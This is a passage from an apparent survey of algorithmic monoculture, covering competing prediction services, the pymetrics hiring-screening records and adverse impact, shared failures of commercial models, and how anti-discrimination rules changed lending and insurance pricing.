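The models had become more alike. On the census income data, a measure of how much their predictions differed fell by half. Suppose two models are each right about 80% of people and make mistakes independently. Then only 4% of people are misjudged by both. If extra data raises each model's accuracy to 85% but makes their predictions identical, both misjudge the same 15%. Gradwohl and colleagues found the same effect of correlation for lenders, but here the models become correlated because the firms fill the gaps in their own data.

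The result depends on users being able to tell good predictions from bad. Users who choose a model at random get the models' average accuracy, so they gain from the purchases. Kwon and colleagues also measured accuracy after the buying stopped and did not count the discounts as a benefit, which may make data purchases look worse for users than they are.

### Why each group ends up with one service

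Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, studied the loop mathematically and reached a more favourable conclusion. They call a model's average error for a group its risk. The market follows risk-reducing dynamics if it meets two conditions:

- when a group changes how it divides its time among the services, its average risk doesn't rise, taking the current models as fixed;
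- when a service updates its model, the average risk of its users doesn't rise, taking the current users as fixed.

Nobody has to plan ahead or anticipate anyone else's reaction. The total risk in the market is

$$\sum_i \sum_j \beta_i\,\alpha_{ij}\,R_i(\theta_j)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the size of group $i$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of its use that goes to service $j$, and $R_i(\theta_j)$ is the risk of that service's model for the group. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one above.) A group's move changes only that group's part of the sum, and an update changes only that service's part. Neither can raise the part it changes, so the total never rises. With the two map apps, it fell from 24 to 16 to 9.

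A market can stop changing without being stable, because a stable equilibrium must also survive small disturbances. If each map app had 50 people from each group, both would estimate 15 minutes and nobody would have a reason to switch. But if one person from group A moved to app 1, that app's estimate would drop slightly, more of group A would follow, and the groups would separate.

Dean and colleagues prove that if groups and services keep adjusting until they can't improve any further, each group normally uses a single service at a stable equilibrium, though several groups can share one service. A group can stay divided only among services that are all already ideal for it, and a tiny change in what people need would upset that balance.

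Several services can also predict more accurately than one. A single map app would estimate 15 minutes for everyone, with a squared error of 25, while two apps eventually estimate 10 and 20 minutes and make no errors. More generally, suppose a service splits into two identical copies, each with half of its users. If the original model wasn't ideal for every group it served, this split is unstable, and a small disturbance moves the market towards a lower total risk.

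In a simulation with 50 groups, Dean and colleagues repeatedly split services until there were as many services as groups. Total risk fell, but some groups' risk rose when a new service was added. The market can also settle into a stable arrangement that is much worse than the best one.

In a test based on Californian census data, three services predicted commuting times for six racial groups, and each group ended up with one service. People may not mind this in a map app, but separation by race could itself be harmful in other markets. Dean and colleagues leave that to be judged for each application.

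### Services that know only their own users

*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of specialisation as a trap. A service with only one kind of user can't learn to serve others, who stay away because it serves them badly.

In the model studied by Narang and colleagues, each user has a favourite platform for reasons unrelated to its current accuracy, such as habit. The user goes there with probability $\tau$ and otherwise picks whichever platform is most accurate for them. Narang and colleagues prove that when $\tau$ is at least one half, there are markets in which some platform ends up with an arbitrarily large error on the whole population, even though a model that works well for everyone exists. In experiments with film ratings, census data and product reviews, they found large gaps even when $\tau$ was only 0.3.

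This result and the finding that competition reduces total risk can both hold in the same market, as the last two columns of the map app table show, because the two papers measure different things. Dean and colleagues count each person's error at the services they use, while Narang and colleagues test each model on everyone, including people who never use it. In the markets constructed for the proof, each user's favourite platform ends up as the most accurate one for that user. The trap then harms a platform that wants to expand, or people who later have to use a platform that never learned about them, but not the platform's existing users.

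The results also depend on assumptions about loyalty. Groups end up with a single service only if everyone eventually moves to the service that suits them best. Suppose 20% of each group stay with the wrong map app out of habit. The market then stops at round 2, and those people keep getting estimates that are off by 8 minutes. Existing users can therefore suffer when their loyalty is unrelated to what they need from the model.

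### Learning from rivals' models

Narang and colleagues propose that a service escape the trap by probing its rivals' models. To do this, the service samples people from the whole population, including those it doesn't serve, collects the rivals' predictions for them, and trains on these predictions alongside its own users' data. It needs to know the relevant characteristics of the people in the sample but not the correct answers. Developers of language models already do something similar when they train one model on another's output.

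Probing works only if the rivals give good answers. It works if most rivals are accurate for everyone, or if the service knows which ones are. It also works if every rival is specialised but the service knows which one each kind of person prefers, because the service can then query the rival that is most accurate for that kind of person.

In the census experiment, where models predicted whether people had a job, only one service used this last method. Its accuracy on the whole population rose from about 60% to 78%, within about a percentage point of a model trained on everyone. In a test of different sample sizes, 50 probes were enough to reach about 78%.

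These figures measure how good the probing service became, not whether users were better off. If every service copied the others, their models would presumably become more alike, and users could lose good options as they did when Kwon and colleagues let rivals buy data. One generalist among several specialists is less risky and would help people who can't easily find the right specialist.

### Better data and fewer options

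The firms discussed so far specialise by accident. A firm could also study its rivals' models and deliberately choose the predictions that win the most users. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) shows that better data can make users worse off when firms compete this way.

In one example, 60% of users need the answer "yes" and 40% need "no". Three firms compete, and each user picks a firm that gives the right answer if any firm does. At first the firms can't tell users apart. If all three said "yes" to everyone, each would get a third of the market, but a firm that switched to "no" would get 40%. So two firms say "yes", one says "no", and every user finds a correct answer.

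With better data, the firms can now divide the users into two halves. In the first half, 60% need "no" and 40% need "yes", so the firms still offer both answers. In the second half, 80% need "yes" and 20% need "no". A firm that said "no" to this half would get 20% of it instead of a third, so all three say "yes". One user in ten now can't get the right answer from any firm, even though the lowest error rate a single firm could achieve has fallen from 40% to 30%.

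The general rule is that, among users who look identical to the firms, those who need the less common answer get it only if their share is above $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of firms. If $a(x)$ is the share of users with data $x$ who need the less common answer, then the share of all users with no correct option is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{a(x) < 1/m\}\big]$$

Better data does harm when it pushes $a(x)$ from just above $1/m$ to just below it. Improving the data further helps again, and with perfect data everyone gets the right answer. Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals in image classification experiments that gave three to eight competing firms the outputs of five existing neural networks. A network that would have made a single firm less accurate sometimes left users better off under competition.

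Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, study the same kind of competition and are more optimistic about it. Each firm in turn retrains its model, weighting each person by $1/(1+\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the number of rivals that already predict that person correctly. This weight is the firm's chance of winning the person with a correct prediction. Welfare is the share of people for whom at least one firm is right. The table shows how much welfare rose in three datasets, two on reoffending and one on incomes, when all the firms began with the same model.

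| Number of firms | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +28% | +52% | +17% |
| 3 | +44% | +62% | +22% |
| 6 | +50% | +64% | +23% |

Most of the gain came from the first few firms, and the market nearly settled within two rounds. In one case with three firms, the firm that moved first won 36% of the market with a model that was right about fewer than half of all people. It won that share because it was the only firm with a correct prediction for 28.5% of the market.

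The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Einav and Rosenfeld compare competing firms with firms that all use the same model, while Jagadeesan and colleagues compare markets with better and worse data. When Einav and Rosenfeld also varied the data, they found the same reversal. In a market with two firms, everyone got a correct prediction from at least one firm when the firms used only two pieces of information about each person, compared with 84% when they used all the available information.

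In both papers, high welfare is easy to reach when there are only two possible answers. If one firm says yes to everyone and another says no to everyone, each person has a firm that is right about them, although neither firm has learned anything. Having such a firm is useful only to people who can recognise the right answer, as they might with a song recommendation. It means little for predictions of reoffending, where the person concerned doesn't choose the model. Einav and Rosenfeld acknowledge that their results rely on well-informed users and on firms knowing how well their rivals predict, and that real firms may keep their models private or lock their customers in.

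### Groups too small for a service of their own

The $1/m$ rule disadvantages small groups whose needs differ from those of people who look similar in the data. If such a group makes up 5% of these people, more than 20 firms must compete before one of them gains by serving the group. The threshold is somewhat lower if people leave the market when no firm is right about them, as in Einav and Rosenfeld's model. A firm that ignores the group then loses its members, so by the same reasoning the group needs a share of only $1/(m+1)$. Data that let firms recognise the group would solve the problem at any group size, because a firm could then give the group the right answer without losing other users.

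When services simply retrain on their own users, competition can help or harm a small group, depending on which larger groups it resembles. Suppose ten people in group C need 35 minutes to walk a kilometre. A single map app would estimate about 16 minutes, which is 19 too few. With two apps, group C would join group B's app, which would estimate about 21 minutes, still 14 too few. If group C instead needed 15 minutes, the single app's compromise between the larger groups would happen to be exactly right for it, and the arrival of a second app would leave it with an error of about 4.5 minutes.

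A third app could specialise in group C. In Dean and colleagues' model, such an app can survive with ten users, because running a service costs nothing and the main theory leaves out the difficulty of learning from small samples. A real firm has to cover its costs and, judging by Elzayn and Fish's model of data investment, would probably buy little data on so few people. If group C stays with group B's app, group C faces the problem Zhang and colleagues found with a single service, where the larger group dominates retraining.

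A new app would have to attract people before it had any data about them. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2023) shows that a recommendation platform with a worse algorithm can keep its users because it has more data. A user who switched alone to the platform with the better algorithm would get recommendations based only on their own data, so everyone stays. Sharing data between the platforms removes this advantage but encourages users to free-ride. Platforms learn by sometimes recommending things that may turn out badly, and each user would rather leave those recommendations to other users and benefit from what the platforms learn.

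Probing can't fill the gap either if no rival serves group C well, because the answers would carry the rivals' mistakes over to the new app.

### Adding a fairness rule

None of these researchers required the competing models to meet a fairness criterion. The map apps suggest that imposing one on each firm could do harm. Once the groups have separated, group A uses app 1, which estimates 10 minutes, and group B uses app 2, which estimates 20, so everyone gets a perfect estimate. But an auditor who tested app 1 on both groups would find no error for group A and an error of 10 minutes for group B. If each app had to have equal errors for the two groups, both would estimate 15 minutes and everyone's estimate would be off by 5 minutes. The rule would do no harm if the apps could give each group its own estimate and had the data to do so.

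If the rule applied only to an app's actual users, it could help group C. Suppose groups B and C share an app, and B needs 20 minutes while C needs 35. The app would have to estimate 27.5 minutes to make their errors equal. Group C's error would fall from about 14 minutes to 7.5, while group B's would rise from about 1.4 to 7.5. Group B would stay if the only alternative were an app that estimates 10 minutes. But a new app that ignored the rule could estimate 20 minutes and take all of group B, much as a rival insurer takes the low-cost customers from a shared pool. If group C's ten users were enough to keep the old app running, they would have it to themselves, with a perfect estimate. If not, they would have to follow group B to the new app, where their error would again be about 14 minutes.

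## Records of deployed systems used by many firms

Researchers can use a shared vendor's records to check whether it leads to systemic rejection, which they cannot do with any single employer's records. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games.

### One vendor and 156 employers

The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5, who make up about 58% of applicants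 on average. A typical position receives about 2,400 applications, so a recruiter is unlikely to look at anyone without a recommendation.

This process could easily make employers' decisions similar. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone who plays badly takes the same results to every other employer on the platform during that time. Of the models, 42 served positions at more than one company. Two companies with the same model give an applicant the same score, although few people in the records applied to both.

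### How pooling hides adverse impact

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled applications in the same way and also found no adverse impact.

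Bommasani and colleagues object that the American guidelines apply to each job separately. The invented example below adapts one from Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026).

| | Black applicants | Recommended | White applicants | Recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 200 | 140 (70%) | 100 | 70 (70%) | 1.0 |
| Finance job | 100 | 30 (30%) | 200 | 100 (50%) | 0.6 |
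| Both jobs pooled | 300 | 170 (57%) | 300 | 170 (57%) | 1.0 |

The finance job clearly fails the test, but the pooled ratio is exactly 1, even though the tool doesn't favour Black applicants for either job. Most of the Black applicants applied for the job for which the tool recommends more people, which cancels out their lower chances in finance. In Stanford HAI's version, the tool also recommends Black applicants especially often for warehouse jobs, which would hide the gap too.

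Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance, so they also applied a standard correction. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact against them. Without the correction, the number was 136 (17.6%). The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions (5.3%) showed adverse impact, and these received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants.

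Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions. They would have received 11,513 more recommendations at the rate of the most-selected group, an average gap of 29 percentage points. Those extra recommendations would have raised the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, above the rate for white applicants. Black applicants must therefore have done relatively well in other positions, or applied more often to positions where most applicants were recommended, as in the table.

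Dividing applicants by sex as well as race increases the share of applications that went to positions with adverse impact against the applicant's group. The share was about 44% for Black women and 35% for Black men. Part of the increase comes from a stricter standard, because each group's rate has to be close to the highest rate among more groups.

The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Smith (2026) interviewed the researchers about possible causes of the gaps. One of them, Sarah Bana, guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone close to poverty may approach risk differently from someone who has never gone hungry. The models also learn from each employer's current staff, who may not be very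 diverse. Bana stressed that the study has no causal evidence. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position. Official guidance on New York City's hiring-audit law does not appear to require this. The approach works less well for positions with few applicants. If an employer recommends 9 of 15 white applicants and 5 of 15 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.56, but the difference is not statistically significant. An auditor who looked only at single positions could miss a vendor whose models all had a moderate gap of this kind, so pooled figures still have some use.

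### Rejection from every position

A person who applies to several positions may fail everywhere through bad luck alone. To allow for this, Bommasani and colleagues compare the observed rate of systemic rejection with an independence baseline, the rate one would expect if the positions' decisions were unrelated. If position $j$ recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the baseline for someone who applies to $k$ positions is

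$$\Pr(\text{no recommendation}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k)$$

For two positions, this is the first term in Gradwohl and colleagues' formula for two lenders, and any excess over it is the covariance between the two decisions. Their formula covers only people who deserved a loan, while the pymetrics figures include all applicants, qualified or not.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the baseline would be about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the baseline from the actual rejection rates of the positions each person chose, and the observed rate was significantly above it for every number of applications. The figure for four applications is more reliable than the figure for ten, because 35,712 people applied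 to exactly four positions and only 522 applied to ten, about 21 of whom got no recommendation.

The rate can exceed the baseline even when the models make no mistakes, because accurate decisions are also correlated when some applicants are weaker than others, as in Dwork and Ilvento's example. If half of all applicants had an 80% chance of rejection at each position and the other half had a 20% chance, 21% would be rejected from all four positions they applied for, compared with a baseline of about 6%. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of the applicants' ability, so they can't tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

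### A comparison with fictitious applicants

Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and recorded which led to a callback. The experimenters rarely sent the same application twice, so Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one person.

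In this experiment, systemic rejection was close to the baseline. After four applications, 28.9% of the fictitious applicants had no callback, compared with a predicted 33.3%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences between observed and predicted rates were consistent with chance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that systemic rejection above the baseline may therefore be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor.

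The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Kline and his co-authors deliberately made their applications equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in ability that lead some real people to fail repeatedly. Real applicants would probably exceed the baseline even if every employer relied on its own recruiters. Also, after ten applications, the share with no callback in the experiment (3.2%) was similar to the share with no recommendation at pymetrics (4%), but the baselines were very different because a callback is much harder to get than a recommendation.

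### Applying more widely

Job seekers might avoid systemic rejection by applying to more positions. The models always give the same answer for the same game results, so pymetrics could calculate how applicants would have fared in positions they never applied to. It did this for a random sample and produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Everyone got recommendations from at least 52 models, or about 11% of them.

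Nobody applies for every job on a platform, so Bommasani and colleagues also ran a narrower version of the simulation. It drew at random from the models each person had faced, plus any model that shared at least one applicant with those. This pool averaged 145 models per person. Systemic rejection first fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, compared with 10 under the independence baseline.

An average over all applicants understates the problem for those recommended least often. The person recommended by 52 of the 495 models would have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendation from 25 models chosen at random, and would need to apply to about 60 to reduce that chance to 0.1%. People actually applied to 1.24 positions on average. If everyone applied to 25, employers would receive about 20 times as many applications and would presumably recommend a smaller share of them. The simulation doesn't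 account for this.

### What the hiring records leave out

The records end with a recommendation, so they don't show who got a job. The earlier objection about a fixed number of jobs applies here too. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that reaching a human recruiter helps someone who isn't hired very much, apart from some encouragement or interview practice.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out many people and positions. They expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result. The totals are probably too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if the people or employers who provided this information differ from the rest.

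The study covers a single vendor, pymetrics, which assesses applicants with games, and software that reads CVs may behave differently. About 84% of the people in the records applied to only one position through pymetrics. The records leave out applications made through other vendors, so a person whom every pymetrics model rejected may have had offers from employers that didn't use pymetrics.

Bommasani and colleagues report adverse impact by race, but they report systemic rejection only for all applicants together. Their results therefore don't show whether Black applicants were more likely to be rejected everywhere, and a market-level fairness criterion would need that comparison. They also didn't observe any employer adopting or dropping a fairness policy. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from all its models, so the study can't compare them with untreated models to see whether those efforts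 reduced adverse impact.

Other researchers would struggle to fill these gaps. The agreement with pymetrics let the researchers publish unfavourable results but required them to delete the data when their access ended. American employers report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC only as totals, so the agency can't use those reports to follow one applicant across firms. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, and that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

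### Shared failures among commercial models

Earlier evidence comes from tasks in which researchers know the right answer. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examines commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of written reviews. It covers eleven datasets and three systems for each task, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The table shows three of the datasets, with the independence baseline calculated from the systems' error rates.

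| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, baseline | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Facial expressions (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Reviews (YELP) | 4%, 11%, 49% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Better models did little for the cases that every system got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system improved on a set of 12,000 reviews. It corrected its errors on 78 reviews that both rivals misjudged but made new errors on 78 others that they also misjudged, so the number of shared failures did not fall. On average, cases that both rivals misjudged accounted for 27% of a system's possible improvements but only 10% of its actual ones. In the models of competition in the previous section, a firm gained most by correcting mistakes that its rivals also made, but these companies may not have known which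 mistakes those were.

Toups and colleagues also compared two models and two dermatologists who classified 656 images of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Both models misclassified the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. This kind of uneven correlation makes two individually fair lenders unfair together. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few images in each category. The dermatologists' results were more alike than the models', but the similarity did not vary significantly with skin tone. Human decisions can therefore be far from independent, which is another reason to be cautious about the experiment with fictitious applicants.

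Some of these shared failures may occur because certain cases are hard for anyone. Toups and colleagues found that all three systems failed more often on faces whose expression people disagreed about, but also failed together on some faces that nearly everyone labelled the same way. Difficulty alone could explain the results only if about a quarter of cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average.

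Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that the apparent agreement between models depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. They studied the answers of 72 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. The models seemed to agree far more than they would if their answers were independent. Most of this excess disappeared when the baseline allowed some questions to be harder than others, and some correlations became slightly negative.

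Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a monoculture, because researchers usually have to infer difficulty from the models' answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, a question that every model got wrong counted as hard, and the correlation between the models seemed to vanish. It reappeared when they added models from other companies.

The pymetrics records have the same limitation. Every assessment comes from one vendor, so an applicant whom most of its models reject might be a poor fit for most jobs or might have been rejected because of a flaw in the games. Evidence from another vendor or from people's performance at work could distinguish between these explanations. In the interview with Smith, Bana advised employers to regularly let a random sample of applicants past the first stage and see how they do, which would provide such evidence.

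### One lender's prices

Credit records are useful because a lender eventually learns who repaid. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 on an American online platform that approves and prices loans automatically. The platform doesn't record race or sex, so they estimated both from borrowers' names.

Coots and colleagues tested for discrimination by comparing profits across groups, an idea that goes back to Becker. A lender that judges risk correctly and prices each loan accordingly should earn about the same return from every group. If it earns more from one group, it has probably charged those borrowers too much for their risk.

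| | Average interest rate | Default rate | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White borrowers | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black borrowers | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers, but the difference was too small to cover their higher rate of default. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers paid less than white borrowers, and women paid more than men. The platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans, so its policy should have made loans to Black borrowers and men slightly more profitable than other loans.

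The likely cause is inaccurate risk estimates. The platform did not release its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a similar model on the same information. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated the risk for women. The platform's interest rates suggest the same errors, because at any given rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

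A model that included race and sex largely corrected these errors. Using it would have reduced approvals of Black applicants by about 3 percentage points, raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, and increased approvals of women by about 1.5 points. Fair lending law forbids lenders to use race or sex this way. The ban also limits how much competition can help women who pay too much. A rival could profit by offering them cheaper loans, but it would have to identify low-risk borrowers from other information.

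The profit test works only for loans that a lender makes. If the platform had rejected some Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly, the test would not have detected the unfair rejections.

It also doesn't cover people who turned down an offer, and most did. In a second set of records, from 2021 to 2023, only 14.7% of approved applicants took the loan. Black borrowers and men might have been less profitable because they shopped around more and accepted only the best offers. To check this, Coots and colleagues predicted the return on each approved loan as if everyone had accepted the first offer. The gaps between the groups remained, so shopping around probably doesn't explain them. But the prediction is based on repayments by people who did accept, and it could be wrong if other lenders used information this platform lacked to attract the safer borrowers.

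The records also don't show what happened to the approved applicants who didn't take the loan. Some presumably found a cheaper one, and others may have decided not to borrow. Black applicants accepted 16.4% of offers and white applicants 13.4%. The platform may have underestimated Black applicants' risk and offered them good terms, or other lenders may have offered them worse ones. Hispanic applicants accepted 18.8% of offers, although the lender's return on their loans was about the same as on loans to white borrowers.

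## Studies of markets where competition or anti-discrimination rules changed

Researchers have studied several markets before and after the law changed. Most of these laws ban firms from using certain information, such as a customer's sex or a job applicant's criminal record. Few of the studies involve machine learning, so they are better evidence of how firms and customers react to a rule than of how algorithms behave.

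### When insurers can't price by sex

A 2004 EU directive required equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services, but let member states exempt insurance. According to the consultancy Oxera (2018), every member state used the exemption for life insurance and annuities, and almost all used it for other products such as car insurance. In March 2011, the European Court of Justice ruled in the Test-Achats case that an exemption with no time limit was inconsistent with EU law. Insurers had to stop pricing by sex on 21 December 2012.

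An insurer can still use other information about customers, some of which is correlated with their sex. In the invented example below, 40 of 100 young men and 10 of 100 young women drive pickups. The men cost 1,200 a year each to insure and the women 800, whatever they drive.

| | Price using sex | Price after dropping sex | Price without proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a pickup | 1,200 | 1,120 | 1,000 |
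| Man with another car | 1,200 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Woman with a pickup | 800 | 1,120 | 1,000 |
| Woman with another car | 800 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Average man | 1,200 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| Average woman | 800 | 976 | 1,000 |

Once the insurer drops sex from its model, it charges the drivers of each kind of car their average cost. Pickups become more expensive because four fifths of their drivers are men. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, express this kind of price with a formula, which for two sexes becomes

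$$\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,\Pr(d \mid x)$$

where $\mu(x,d)$ is the expected cost of a customer of sex $d$ with other characteristics $x$. The factor $\Pr(d \mid x)$ is in effect a guess at the customer's sex. Nobody has to intend this, because a model that fits past claims well makes the guess automatically. Replacing that factor with each sex's share of all customers gives the last column of the table, which corresponds to one of the methods that Boonen and colleagues tested.

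In this example, simply dropping sex closes most of the gap between the average man and the average woman. But a woman with a pickup pays 320 more than before, twice the increase for a woman with another car. The method in the last column avoids this, but the insurer has to record each customer's sex to use it. It would also expose the insurer to adverse selection, since a rival that dropped sex could offer drivers of other cars a price of 960.

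How much proxies matter depends on age. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, fitted a pricing regression to about 37,700 car insurance contracts that a German insurer held in 2011 and predicted prices under both methods. The prices were close for most customers but differed for young and old drivers, and most of all for young women. One likely proxy is engine power, which averaged 78 kilowatts for men aged 21 to 25 and 59 for women of that age. The study does not use machine learning, and it predicts the effect of the EU ban instead of observing prices afterwards. Aseervatham et al. also note that the European Commission's guidelines let insurers use factors correlated with sex if they are true risk factors in their own right.

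A regulator could go further and require each insurer's prices to be statistically independent of sex, which is a version of demographic parity. Lindholm and colleagues object that this rule would restrict insurers differently depending on their customers. Suppose men and women choose similar cars at one insurer but different cars at another. The first insurer could still price by type of car, but the second could not, even if the car affected claims in the same way at both. The first could then win the second's low-risk customers, although neither had treated men and women differently.

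### California's ban and Montana's repeal

From 1 January 2019, car insurers in California could no longer use sex to set premiums. *Gender-Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (Demirci, 2022) measured the effect using data from a US survey of household spending between 2010 and 2020. Sex had made little difference to older drivers' premiums, so the study used them as a comparison group for drivers under 25.

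Before California banned pricing car insurance by sex, young men there paid about 13% more than young women with similar cars and backgrounds. After the ban, this gap narrowed by about 6 percentage points relative to the gap among older drivers, as premiums fell for young men and rose for young women. Relative to the gap among young drivers in states that still allowed pricing by sex, it narrowed by about 4 points. This second estimate is less secure because it drops to about 1 point and is no longer statistically significant without adjustments for drivers' other characteristics.

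Demirci also used the detailed pricing rules that insurers file with state regulators to examine how they changed their prices. Demirci first applied several machine learning methods to a national travel survey to find out what distinguishes young male drivers. Pickups such as the Ford F-series were among the best predictors. Before the ban, insurers rated the cars typical of young men as about 7% riskier than cars that were equally popular with other drivers, and the difference rose to about 14% after it. Premiums for pickup owners rose by about 9%, whatever their age or sex.

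This is consistent with the invented example, but the evidence on pickups is weaker than the evidence on the gap between men and women. The 9% figure compares pickup owners only with other Californians, so a nationwide rise in the cost of insuring pickups could produce the same figure. The survey also records what people spent, which depends on how much cover they bought as well as its price.

Liability insurance is compulsory in California, and the ban applied to every insurer. The models of price competition predict that some of the transfer will last under these conditions. Some of it did, although the study does not track whether anyone switched insurers.

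Montana repealed a similar ban in 2021. *Montana Auto Insurers Often Charge Women More Since State Repealed Ban* (2022), by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, compared four large insurers' prices for the state's minimum required cover. Two charged women more, one charged men more and one charged both the same. The differences reached $230 a year. Without a comparison group, this is weak evidence of how the repeal affected average prices. It does show that a gap at one insurer need not exist across the market, because a woman who compared all four could avoid the two that charged women more. Someone who accepted the first quote might pay the full difference.

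### Unisex annuities and redesigned products

An annuity gives a retired person an income for life in return for a lump sum. Women live longer on average, so an insurer that prices by sex pays a woman less each year than a man with the same savings. Requiring the same terms for both therefore transfers money from men to women.

Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009), in *Redistribution by insurance market regulation*, estimated the size of this transfer in the United Kingdom, where people with certain pension savings had to buy an annuity but could choose among several types. The country had no ban at the time, so the results come from an economic model fitted to data on annuity buyers. They did not use machine learning.

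Their main finding is that insurers could undo part of the transfer by redesigning annuities. Suppose one annuity pays 100 a year for life, while another pays 120 a year for ten years and 60 a year after that. Someone who lives ten more years receives 1,000 from the first and 1,200 from the second, while someone who lives 25 more years receives 2,500 and 2,100. People who expect to die sooner therefore prefer the second annuity, and more of them are men. The insurer can offer good terms on it without asking anyone's sex, so men keep some of what the ban would have taken.

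The table shows how the transfer depends on what insurers can offer when people are moderately risk-averse. When insurers can vary the payments, the model gives a range of outcomes, so those rows show the smallest transfer and the largest loss of efficiency in that range.

| Annuities available | Transfer to women (share of retirement wealth) | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The same level payments for everyone | 7.1% | None |
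| Any pattern of payments | At least 3.4% | Up to 0.02% |
| Payments that rise or fall at a constant rate | At least 2.3% | Up to 0.14% |
| Any pattern, if buyers cannot save | Possibly none | None |

The last row may seem odd. If retired people couldn't save, an insurer could offer an annuity whose payments stayed level until a very old age and then dropped steeply. People who expected to die earlier would lose almost nothing from the drop, while people who expected a long life would avoid the annuity. This would separate the two groups completely, and neither would subsidise the other. When people can save, someone who expects a long life could buy this annuity and put money aside for later, so it separates the groups less effectively.

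Finkelstein and her co-authors conclude that redesign could undo up to half of the transfer, but their detailed results range from 43% for people who strongly dislike risk to 71% for those who mind it least.

The model leaves out two responses seen or predicted elsewhere. Insurers might start to price by occupation or address, much as Californian insurers raised their risk scores for pickups. Men might also stop buying annuities if buying were voluntary, and Finkelstein and colleagues suspect the efficiency loss would then be larger. But British insurers offered only a few simple payment patterns, mostly level ones, so the most elaborate redesigns in the model may exaggerate what insurers would do.

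### Community rating in New York

Under community rating, an insurer charges everyone the same price for a given health plan, regardless of age, sex or health. In April 1993, New York required it for plans sold to individuals and small firms. Nobody had to buy insurance, and critics predicted a "death spiral" of adverse selection, in which each price rise would drive more people to drop their coverage.

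Premiums rose by at least 20% for about 40% of people with individual policies and fell by at least 20% for 18% of them. One insurer raised its price for single men under 30 by 170%.

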